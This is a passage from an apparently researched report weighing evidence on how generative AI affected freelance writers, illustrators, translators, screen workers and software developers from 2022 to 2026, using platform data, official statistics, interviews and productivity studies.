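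Liu and colleagues found that the value of completed transactions fell even more than the number of job posts did, so freelancers lost paid work. The drop in posts alone would not have shown this, because as few as a quarter of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hiring, and clients might have stopped posting only jobs they would never have filled.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a fall of between a fifth and a third in the freelance writing market during ChatGPT's first year. A decline that began before ChatGPT could explain part of that fall. Qiao and colleagues' records of individual freelancers start in May 2022 and their market totals in January 2022, which is probably too late to rule out an earlier decline. But Liu and colleagues' data start in September 2021 and show no divergence between exposed and other markets before ChatGPT's release. Freelance writers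 therefore had good reason to worry in early 2023. The evidence on programmers is too contradictory to support a similar conclusion.

### Lower prices and checking work

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that the remaining freelance jobs increasingly involve correcting a first draft the client has made with AI, for less than clients used to pay for original work. Translators had already experienced this change when agencies began giving them machine translations to edit. Correcting a fluent but wrong translation can take more care than starting afresh, yet it pays less. Rajpal also expects freelancers to lose skills, because they learn mainly through paid work and would spend those hours removing a machine's errors. The correction work could also disappear as AI makes fewer errors. The paper's argument about where the market is heading draws on interviews that are still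 in progress, and it does not measure pay or skill.

In Hasan's interviews, a former graphic designer recalled an unwritten rule among local freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. By 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then AI and design websites such as Canva. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said, which is much what the inflection-point model predicts. Another freelancer described clients who offered less and explained, "I can do this with AI, too," a claim that could lower the price even if the client never used AI or was wrong about what it could do.

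Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their own work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen were in both groups. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind" because each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls when competitors and clients use it too. Eleven of the 16 thought the replacement would mainly affect others, such as beginners or people in another field. The journalists and copywriters interviewed in Budapest in 2023 had said much the same about junior staff.

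These accounts show how AI could reduce pay, but not how often it does. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and most were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

### How far the findings extend

Online freelancing is a small part of the world's work. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.5 million people had obtained work through freelance platforms by 2020, 2.3 million of them full-time. The 8.5 million are less than 0.3 per cent of the world's workers. Other figures are much larger, partly because they include people who register and never find work. Qiao and colleagues, for example, cite a count of over 160 million registered accounts.

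Liu and colleagues estimate that the whole platform they studied lost about $10 million in transactions a year, too little to show up in any country's employment statistics. The loss could still be serious for individuals. About 92 per cent of the freelancers came from developing economies, and those who earned regularly and did not switch to other work lost around $1,230 a year, equal to 18 per cent of average GDP per person in those economies.

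The records also do not show where the work went. A client who no longer posts a job for a product description may have written the text with ChatGPT, given the task to an employee who now has time for it, hired someone through another website or gone without. Only some of these mean that paid human work disappeared. Hui and colleagues cite research that few freelancers use several platforms and that online hiring seldom replaces offline hiring, but that research dates from 2017, before clients could use ChatGPT.

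A 30 per cent fall in freelance writing posts does not imply that employers will need 30 per cent fewer writers. Staff writers do many things besides producing text, and dismissing them is slow and expensive. A company that needs less writing may first buy less from freelancers. If so, freelancers' losses would partly protect staff writers.

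## Illustrators, writers, translators and performers

In many creative trades, a large share of workers are freelancers. National statistics on jobs and pay mostly cover employees, while the reports that frightened creative workers in 2023 came largely from freelancers and small studios. Both can be accurate, because freelance income in an occupation may have fallen sharply while payroll jobs held steady.

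### Who the official figures count

Each year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. The survey counts illustrators as fine artists, a category that had 11,220 workers nationwide in May 2025, according to figures reproduced by Adobe, the design software company. Because the survey leaves out the self-employed, that number presumably excludes most Americans who draw for a living.

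The Census Bureau's American Community Survey questions households instead, so it includes freelancers. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, prefers it for that reason. But people who leave a trade are no longer counted in its average income. Suppose ten illustrators earn $50,000 each. Four lose all their work and retrain as plumbers, and the other six pick up a few of their clients and earn $52,000 each. Average income in the trade rises by 4 per cent, although total income falls by 38 per cent.

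Makridis used both surveys to compare artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or assist with. Composers and music directors scored 0.70, animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. Up to 2024, employees' earnings changed at a similar rate in more and less exposed occupations, though some of the more exposed ones added jobs more slowly in 2023. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022. They also earned slightly more in 2023, but this gain partly faded the next year.

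These results count against a general collapse in artists' earnings. They are weaker evidence about illustrators, because the scores cover language models and not image generators. The longer hours are also ambiguous. They began in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and an artist whose fees have fallen may work longer to earn the same amount.

### Illustrators and graphic designers

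Some of the earliest detailed reports of lost work came from China's video game industry. In April 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that Amber Yu, a freelance illustrator, used to earn 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional poster. From February, game companies stopped commissioning posters from her and offered her a tenth of her old rate to correct lighting and misshapen bodies in AI-generated images. At a studio in Chongqing, five of the 15 character illustrators lost their jobs that year, and a colleague thought AI was partly to blame.

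Liu and Liu (2023), in *Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over*, reported similar changes that month. One supplier of game art had dismissed about 30 per cent of its staff in three months. An industry veteran said the price of drawing a character had fallen from at least 8,000 yuan to about 2,000. Another illustrator had agreed to draw 65 sketches at 120 yuan ($17.70) each, according to the MIT Media Lab, but after the first draft the client replaced him with an AI tool that cost 2 cents an image.

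The most alarming number was a recruiter's estimate that illustrator jobs in China's gaming industry had fallen by about 70 per cent in a year. This is a poor measure of AI's effect, because the recruiter also blamed regulation and a slowing economy. China had stopped licensing new games for months from 2021, and some art designers told Liu and Liu that this was the real reason for the layoffs. Guo and Wen (2025) note in *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry* that the industry's revenue also fell by 10.3 per cent in 2022, its sharpest drop in eight years.

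Changes in the work itself are better evidence of AI's effect than the fall in orders. A licensing freeze can explain why a studio orders fewer posters, but not why it would ask an illustrator to repair an AI-generated poster for a tenth of the fee. Guo and Wen interviewed nine people in the industry between 2023 and 2025 and found that the losses at art suppliers had continued. An artist at one small supplier said the company had laid off more than half its staff and might go bankrupt because clients were using AI. Employees of other studios confirmed that they now made simple images in-house that they would once have ordered from suppliers.

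Character art was safer because studios sell characters and their costumes directly to players, many of whom object to AI images. After players noticed in February 2023 that an illustrator had used AI for a poster for the game *Alchemy Stars*, the developer promised not to use AI-made artwork. An art director in California told researchers that their studio avoided AI entirely, partly because fans were "pretty aggressively not into it". Public hostility to AI, which in other circumstances might be a sign of moral panic, has probably saved some illustrators' jobs. It has also led some studios to use AI without admitting it, as Guo and Wen's title suggests.

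The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 212,720 graphic designers working for employers in the United States in May 2023. A year later there were 214,260, according to *Graphic Designers salary*, a website that republishes the bureau's figures. By May 2025 the number had fallen 8 per cent, to 197,830. That drop is far outside the survey's sampling error, which was 0.7 per cent in 2023. Each estimate draws on about three years of responses, so a sudden decline would appear only gradually. Median pay rose from $58,910 to $62,960 over the two years, roughly in line with prices.

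The timing would fit a delayed effect of AI, but design jobs also depend heavily on advertising. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries, describes how advertisers moved spending from television and print to cheaper digital formats, which led large agencies to merge. Both changes would reduce demand for designers even without image generators.

The alarm of early 2023 was about right for freelance illustrators and the staff of art suppliers. Commissions had already disappeared and fees had fallen when reporters spoke to them, and later interviews suggest that the damage lasted. For designers on a payroll, predictions of large job losses by 2024 were too pessimistic. The fall in 2025 makes the alarm look more reasonable, though the cause of that fall is uncertain.

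### Copywriters and other writers

Two Americans became well-known examples of writers who lost their work to ChatGPT. Verma and De Vynck told their stories in *ChatGPT took their jobs. Now they walk dogs and fix air conditioners* (*Washington Post*, June 2023).

Olivia Lipkin, aged 25, was the only writer at a technology start-up in San Francisco. After ChatGPT's release she received fewer and fewer assignments, and managers began to call her "Olivia/ChatGPT" in company messages. The company dismissed her in April without giving a reason. She concluded that AI was the cause after finding messages in which managers wrote that ChatGPT was cheaper than paying a writer.

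Eric Fein had written for businesses for ten years at $60 an hour. Ten regular contracts provided half of his income. In March his largest client told him it was switching to ChatGPT, and the other nine then left for the same reason. One client disliked the results and rehired him, but the work was not enough to support his family, and he enrolled in a course on heating and air conditioning.

Fein's case is better documented than Lipkin's because his clients told him why they were leaving. Lipkin's evidence is strong but indirect, since a start-up that wants to save money might have dismissed its writer anyway. A third writer, whose post Willison (2023) reproduced in April, lost the client who provided most of their income. The client admitted that AI's work was not nearly as good but said he couldn't ignore the profit margin.

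Fein's clients had also accepted that ChatGPT wrote less well than he did. This weakens the argument of the copywriters and journalists interviewed in Budapest that spring, who expected the chatbot's faults to protect them. A client who needs 150 words about a bath mat may be content with a worse description that costs almost nothing. *Shifting Job Expectations in the Era of Generative AI Hype* reports that the Budapest copywriters had themselves noticed small Hungarian companies looking for ways to spend less on marketing.

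In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant collected accounts from copywriters for a series called *AI Killed My Job*. Because he asked for stories from people who had lost work to AI, the series cannot show how common such losses are. The cause of a job loss is not always clear either. *Copywriters who lost work to AI tell their stories* (disassociated, 2025) quotes one contributor who lost a job at a small marketing start-up in spring 2023 "along with most of my coworkers". This was only months after ChatGPT's release, and the company may have dismissed them because it was running out of money.

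On freelance platforms, the market for writing shrank by between a fifth and a third during ChatGPT's first year. But Otis College found that writers in California had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, even though employment in traditional media there fell by 34 per cent. That decline mostly continues an older one, since the number of American reporters was falling long before ChatGPT.

Freelancers who wrote marketing copy and other routine text had good reason to fear for their income in early 2023, and those who stayed calm were probably not worried enough. The fear that writers in general would lose their jobs was exaggerated, at least for the first three years. People who write company annual reports, for example, have so far been much harder to replace than people who write product descriptions.

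### Translators

Translators had worked alongside machine translation for years before ChatGPT, and in the United States their occupation had nearly stopped growing. After a decade of rapid growth, there were 76,100 interpreters and translators in 2018. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number at about 78,300 in 2023, an increase of 3 per cent in five years. Most of that slowdown came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have been its main cause.

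About 32 per cent of the 78,300 were self-employed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no earnings for them. Employees' median pay rose from $49,100 in 2021 to $53,640 in 2022, according to Slator, and to $57,090 in 2023, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. By May 2025 it was $60,170, an increase of 5.4 per cent in two years, which was about enough to keep up with prices.

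A decline in written translation may be hidden in these figures, because they combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. If a hospital hires an interpreter and a publisher lets a translator go, the total doesn't change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the combined occupation to grow by 2 per cent between 2025 and 2035, more slowly than in the average occupation. It expects about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

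Freelance translators report much worse conditions. In a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, about four in ten translators said generative AI had reduced their income. The union published the survey in April 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

Members chose whether to answer, so the true share is hard to determine. In a hypothetical society of 1,000 translators, if 100 replied and 40 reported a loss, the true share could be anywhere from 4 per cent (if none of the other 900 had lost income) to 94 per cent (if all of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but people who have lost work have more reason to complete a questionnaire about AI, so four in ten is probably too high for the membership as a whole. A smaller bias lowers the figure, because translators who gave up the profession may no longer have been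 members.

Respondents also had to judge the cause of their own losses. A translator who receives fewer commissions can rarely tell whether the client turned to ChatGPT, an older translation program or a cheaper competitor. Freelance platform records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, also show translators losing work after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Liu mention a game company that stopped using outside translators in early 2023.

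The translators' alarm about freelance income was about right. Any fear that the occupation would disappear within a few years was excessive, and the stable pay of employed translators and interpreters is good evidence against it. It is not known whether payroll jobs in written translation have declined, because the official category is too broad.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Screenwriters and actors were the creative workers best placed to act on their fears. The Writers Guild of America was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from 14 July to 9 November. Both unions wanted better pay from streaming and limits on AI. According to *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report by the American consulting firm CVL Economics, companies were already using writers' work to train AI programs and actors' likenesses to make digital replicas.

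The writers' and actors' agreements restrict studios' use of AI without banning it. The writers' agreement prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as the work of a writer, a practice that could reduce a human writer's credit and pay. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell a writer if any material they hand over was made with it. Under the actors' agreement, studios need a performer's consent to create a digital replica and must pay for its use. They must also notify the union if they want to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor.

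The strikes show how worried writers and actors were, but not how many had already lost work to AI. In CVL's survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023, three-quarters said that AI had supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. But only a quarter of the businesses had an AI program in place, and another 47 per cent were still planning one or in the early stages. Many respondents must have been describing plans, or cuts in which AI played a minor part.

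Actors have since lost jobs in California, according to Otis College, but so have dancers, whose work AI can hardly do. Fewer productions would explain both losses. Actors' fears persist, however. In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival and said that talent agencies were interested in representing her. Within two days, SAG-AFTRA responded that she was "not an actor" (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026).

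Screen actors lost fewer jobs to AI before 2026 than they had feared, but the agreements may have prevented some losses. If studios would otherwise have scanned background actors once and reused their images for years, the consent rule protected this work, and the survival of those jobs does not show that the fear was foolish. Voice actors face a more immediate risk. CVL expected automatic dubbing to reduce demand for them, and Rest of World reported in 2023 that two Chinese game companies had used AI to voice one actor's characters after the actor came under criminal investigation.

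### The forecast of 203,800 disrupted entertainment jobs

The Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned a report from CVL Economics, which forecast in January 2024 that generative AI would disrupt about 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Film, television and animation accounted for 118,500 of them, or 21.4 per cent of the 555,000 jobs in that industry. Games accounted for 52,400 and music for 1,800.

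CVL combined the expectations of the 300 executives and managers with estimates of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could affect. The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained that a job counted as disrupted if AI consolidated, replaced or eliminated a significant number of its tasks. The 203,800 might therefore include a sound editor who keeps the job but now uses software to clean up the dialogue. In places, however, CVL's report describes the same jobs as "displaced", which most readers would understand as lost.

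The closest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), are for film and video production. Employment fell 36 per cent, from a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026. The table divides that fall into stages.

| Period | Change in US production jobs | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | −55,700 | Cuts to streaming budgets |
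| January to April 2023 | +18,400 | Partial recovery |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | Writers' and actors' strikes |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | Return to work after the strikes |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 | Fewer productions, more use of AI |

The first fall was the largest, and AI cannot have caused much of it. ChatGPT had been out for only two months in January 2023, and no studio could have reorganised its productions around it by then. Otis College attributes the wider decline mainly to the end of "Peak TV", a period when streaming companies competed to make new programmes. They lost heavily and then cut their budgets. The strikes explain the second large fall, and about 60 per cent of the jobs lost in it had come back by February 2024, when employment began to drop again.

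Only the losses in the last stage can be used to test CVL's forecast. Even if AI had caused all 47,600 of them, they would amount to 40 per cent of the 118,500 in the forecast. The comparison is imperfect because CVL's definition of the industry covered many jobs outside production. The final month's employment figure is also preliminary and may be too low, since employment in January 2026 was 15,000 higher.

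Several other causes contributed in those two years. According to the Milken Institute, California had already lost 17,234 entertainment jobs between 2019 and 2023 because its share of the American industry shrank, which means some work moved to other states. But production fell elsewhere too. Screen Global Production's *UK crew unemployment rose as volume of film and TV releases fell 13%* (2026) reports that in Britain, streaming services commissioned 25 per cent fewer programmes and the BBC 13 per cent fewer. When a series is cancelled, drivers, carpenters and make-up artists lose their work along with the visual effects staff, whereas if AI were the main cause, the losses should be concentrated among people who work at a computer.

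Otis College did not find that pattern in California, which lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025. The creative occupations most exposed to AI gained jobs, and the industries with the least exposure did worst compared with the rest of the country. None of the more than 20 creative professionals interviewed by the researchers said AI had replaced an entire role. In post-production, people used it for well-defined tasks such as removing wires from a shot, then spent some of the time they saved checking the results.

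This evidence is too weak to support the study's finding that AI "isn't responsible" for the decline. Its most exposed occupations include software developers, whose numbers could hide losses among smaller groups such as storyboard artists. It attributes half of California's losses to the national decline of creative industries, but its method would include any jobs lost to AI nationwide in that decline. Otis College (2026) also reports, in a companion study, that the number of creative workers in California grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, but this figure is partly a forecast. A regression and recent momentum make up 60 per cent of its weighting, and both would be slow to reflect a sudden drop.

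CVL's figure for film and television was almost certainly too high as a forecast of jobs lost to AI, but it may have been reasonable as a forecast of jobs in which AI changed many of the tasks. In a Census Bureau survey cited by Otis College, 43 per cent of film and sound-recording firms used AI, about twice the average for all American businesses. Official employment surveys do not record how many of a worker's tasks have changed, so they cannot be used to check the milder forecast.

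CVL expected freelancers to suffer more than employees, but left them out of its total because the data on them were poor. Film crews often work on short contracts, so an editor who worked ten months in 2022 and five in 2025 may appear in the payroll figures for some months and not others. Those figures don't show whether the editor lost five months of work because software replaced it or because fewer programmes were made.

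## Programmers and software developers

Programmers were also among the first to fear generative AI. Evidence on their jobs is better than that on film crews because most are employees counted in official surveys. In the United States, demand for programmers fell steeply in 2022 and 2023. Much of that fall came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, but hiring was still weak in late 2026, when AI could do far more of the work.

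### The fall in demand in 2022 and 2023

| Month | Business conditions and layoffs | AI coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | US companies lose the immediate tax deduction for software development | – |
| March 2022 | US Federal Reserve begins to raise interest rates | – |
| May 2022 | US labour market peaks | – |
| June 2022 | – | GitHub Copilot |
| November 2022 | Meta announces 11,000 layoffs | ChatGPT |
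| January 2023 | Amazon announces 18,000 job cuts, Google's parent company 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000 | – |
| March 2023 | Meta announces 10,000 more cuts and Amazon 9,000 more | GPT-4 and the code editor Cursor |
| April 2023 | – | Amazon CodeWhisperer |
| September 2023 | – | Chatbots built into Copilot and Cursor |

Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that advertisements for software jobs peaked before ChatGPT existed. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR at Stanford University, cites two papers that found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations in general also began to decline before ChatGPT's release, but after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

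The layoffs also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused them. Meta announced its first cuts three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the other large companies announced theirs within two months of the release. No company could have reorganised its engineering around a chatbot in that time. Many of the people dismissed were also recruiters or sales staff.

GitHub Copilot is a possible exception, because it went on general release five months before ChatGPT. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites field experiments in which autocomplete tools of this kind made developers about 26 per cent more productive. But hiring was already falling when Copilot was released, and few employers could have used it widely by the end of 2022.

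Most developers who lost their jobs seem to have found work quickly. IT Brew (2023) reported that the unemployment rate among American technology workers was 1.8 per cent in July 2023 and 2.1 per cent in August, when the national rate was 3.8 per cent. The fall in vacancies probably did more harm to people trying to enter the occupation, who had no experience.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and a tax change

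Higher interest rates make it more expensive to fund projects that earn money only years later, as much new software does. The fall in vacancies began soon after March 2022 and affected other staff at technology companies as well as engineers, as would be expected if higher rates caused it. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) tracks vacancies at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. In its data, openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, reached their lowest point in March 2023, and openings for recruiters have nearly quadrupled since mid-2023.

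Interest rates explain the recovery in vacancies less well. The Federal Reserve did not begin to cut rates until September 2024, but engineering vacancies at these companies grew by 29 per cent over the year.

Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Meta nearly doubled its workforce between the end of 2019 and September 2022, and its head, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in November 2022 that he had been wrong to expect the boom to last. Vacancies then fell well below their pre-pandemic level, further than they should have if companies were only correcting this mistake. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that American software vacancies in June 2026 were still 27.5 per cent below their level of February 2020, while total vacancies were back at their level of that month. Companies with too many developers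 might stop hiring for a year or two, but a surplus is a less likely explanation after four years.

The tax change is less well known. Until the end of 2021, American companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From January 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries. Under the old rule it would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so at the 21 per cent corporate rate it would have owed $189,000 in tax on the remaining $900,000, which it had already spent.

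The evidence doesn't support the claim that this rule caused the decline. Its effects should have been largely American and limited to work that counts as research, but SIEPR cites a study that found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in Britain, where companies do not pay American tax on their developers. Payroll records show a similar decline among young American customer service staff, whose work is not research.

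Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that technology vacancies on Indeed that month were 36 per cent below their early 2020 level. If that figure is comparable with Indeed Hiring Lab's later ones for software developers, most of the recovery came after the law changed. But developers' share of all vacancies also rose in most other large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab examined, though not in Germany or France. The tax changes may therefore have deepened the American fall and strengthened the recovery, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of either.

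### Whether developers had a shock of their own

Interest rates and pandemic hiring affected whole industries, so one way to look for an effect of AI is to check whether coders did worse than the industries that employ them. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's jobs had stayed constant as the industry grew or shrank.

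For example, an economy might have a software industry with 1,000 workers, 400 of them coders, and a banking industry with 10,000 workers, 500 of them coders. If software grows by 10 per cent and banking stays the same size, the method predicts 440 coders in software and 500 in banking, or 940 in total. If there are only 910, changes in industry size cannot explain the shortfall of 30.

American employment in programming-heavy jobs was growing by just under 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT, and that rate has since nearly halved, according to The Decoder. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders explains part of this, but Crane and Soto found that a substantial part remained unexplained. They concluded that coders had experienced a shock specific to their occupation around the time ChatGPT was released.

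FRED's *Is AI reducing employment for software coders?* (2026), a post from the St Louis Fed's data service, takes this as evidence that AI is the likely cause. The method cannot support that conclusion, because either of two other factors could produce the same gap between the predicted and actual numbers. The tax change also made developers more expensive than other staff in the same industry, and companies that overhired during the pandemic may have overhired developers in particular.

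Indeed Hiring Lab compared occupations instead of industries. Between May 2022 and May 2026, vacancies generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but from May 2025 they generally recovered most in those same occupations. AI tools were much better by then, so if AI were simply replacing these workers, their vacancies should have kept falling faster than others.

### Computer programmers and software developers

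Some of the most alarming reports about coding jobs describe only a small part of the occupation. Official American statistics put computer programmers (15-1251) and software developers (15-1252) in separate categories, as the website New Bearings shows, though the two titles mean much the same in ordinary speech. Computer programmers write and test code, usually from someone else's specifications. Software developers work out what users need and design the software, and most of them also write code.

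The number of computer programmers was falling long before generative AI. It dropped by 41 per cent between 2008 and 2018, to about 250,000. The economist James Bessen, in a report for Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI, 2026), describes a decades-long decline. This is probably partly because employers now want one person to both design and write the software. Some employers may also have changed the job title without changing the work.

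Software developers are a much larger group than programmers, and their number has grown. Slashdot's *The Case Against an Imminent Software Developer Apocalypse* (2026) gives Bessen's count of 2.5 million in February 2026, 19 per cent more than when ChatGPT came out. This implies a gain of about 400,000 jobs.

The number of computer programmers in the United States fell by 27.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to a widely repeated statistic. The figure excludes software developers, though writers often follow it with a story about a developer who was laid off. If there were still about 250,000 programmers in 2023, the fall would amount to roughly 69,000 jobs, far fewer than developers gained. AI may have hastened the decline, since it is best at turning a finished specification into code. The number of programmers fell by about 5 per cent a year between 2008 and 2018, and by about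 15 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. But the weak hiring that began in 2022 and changes of job title could also have sped up the decline.

Using only the developer figures can mislead in the other direction. Growth of 19 per cent in three and a quarter years is about 5.5 per cent a year, which shows no slowdown, whereas Crane and Soto found a large one. They grouped programming-heavy occupations together, so a programmer retitled "developer" in the same job should not have counted as growth. Their measure is probably the better guide to demand for people who write code.

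### Employment, vacancies and hiring up to late 2026

By most measures, developers' position in the labour market as a whole has not worsened. Lemire (2026) found in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that they made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to $148,000. A comparison of only two years could miss a rise followed by a fall, but a Labor Day essay on the economics blog Noahpinion in September 2026 reported that developers' share of all American jobs had been increasing even as coding agents spread.

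The American information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, nearly three times its average monthly loss over the previous year, according to HCAMag's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). This figure is a limited guide to programmers' employment, because the sector includes publishing and broadcasting and leaves out computer systems design, where about 40 per cent of coders work.

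Vacancies are harder to interpret because the main sources disagree:

- **Indeed:** American software vacancies rose by almost 15 per cent between February 2025 and mid-2026, while all vacancies fell by 7 per cent.
- **Rachitsky:** engineering vacancies at technology companies worldwide grew by 15 per cent in 2025 but by only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026, and were lower than in March.
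- **Dice:** vacancies for software development on this technology job site were 22 per cent lower in early 2026 than a year before, according to HR Dive.

Job titles may explain some of the disagreement. On Dice, jobs with AI in the title rose by 173 per cent over the same year. If an employer now advertises for an "AI engineer" instead of a "software developer", a count based on titles could show a fall where there was none. Indeed Hiring Lab found that titles mentioning AI made up 37 per cent of the increase it measured in software vacancies.

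Indeed Hiring Lab also notes that the recovery began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025. But if the figure in Fortune is comparable, vacancies had hardly risen by July, so the release may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

Hiring looks worse than either employment or vacancies. According to Rachitsky, American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 in 2022, and the number fell every year in between. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to find. A simpler explanation is that fewer people are leaving their jobs. Suppose a company loses 180 developers in a year and wants 60 more than before, so it hires 240. If only 90 leave in a later year and it wants 20 more, it hires 110, which is less than half as many, even though the company is still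 growing.

Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) reports that 12 large technology companies hired about 65 per cent fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019. Senior jobs made up 71 per cent of the rise in software vacancies on Indeed between May 2025 and May 2026. Payroll records show that employment of young developers fell by about 20 per cent, and Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasted this fall with rising vacancies in its headline.

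AI is a plausible cause, because it is good at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give juniors. SIEPR suggests remote work as another. New staff learn more slowly when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues, which makes them less worth hiring.

Demand has also shifted between kinds of developer. The share of engineers who work on the front end, the part of a program that users see, was about 25 per cent lower in early 2026 than in early 2022, according to IT Brew's *'AI code apocalypse' hasn't hit engineers as hard as the industry may think*.

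### How output can rise without fewer jobs

AI systems in 2026 can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a whole day. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report finishing such work in minutes. In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The tools of 2023 mostly suggested the next few lines or answered questions, so the fact that developers kept their jobs that year is weak evidence about what will happen to them later. Evidence from companies that use the newer tools is more informative.

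*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The average per engineer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 per cent of them.

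The company reached its target with more people submitting code. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer roughly doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some were probably managers, who had written little code before and whose output rose most after they adopted AI. The study did not measure how many people the company would have hired without AI.

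AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. He et al. estimate that it raised output 1.46-fold, using a difference-in-differences comparison with coworkers whose use of AI did not change. Output rose substantially among heavy users but not among light users. The pull requests did not get smaller, as they would have if developers had simply split their work to meet the target, and the share later reversed did not rise.

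Because of the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If people must check what AI writes, a company that dismisses developers also loses reviewers, though this one was already handing much of the checking to software.

Demirer and colleagues examined whether the extra code led to more released software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many of the adopter's contemporaries were probably using AI too. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

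| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and people do no more work at the next, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

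[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

where *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and *ρ* measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human work. Their results imply a *ρ* of −3, which means that it can hardly do so at all. If *θ* is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and no amount of code could raise it noticeably further. The people who do the remaining work are then still needed, however fast AI writes.

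This protection would weaken if AI took over more of the later stages. It also depends on customers wanting more software. If each developer can release 30 per cent more but customers want only 10 per cent more, companies need about 85 per cent as many developers as before (1.1/1.3). Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. That could be an early sign that demand is not keeping up, but the data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the unmet demand may be. An analyst quoted by IT Brew describes "an endless supply of backlog" for engineers who finish their work sooner.

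Output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, according to TPRI, but total software output grew even faster, so companies needed more developers. Noy and Zhang thought this might happen if programming became cheap. Bessen expects demand for developers to keep growing for now, but warns that such growth can end. Employment in textiles, steel and car-making also rose for decades while machines made each worker more productive, but automation later eliminated most of the textile jobs.

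## Payroll and employment records across the workforce

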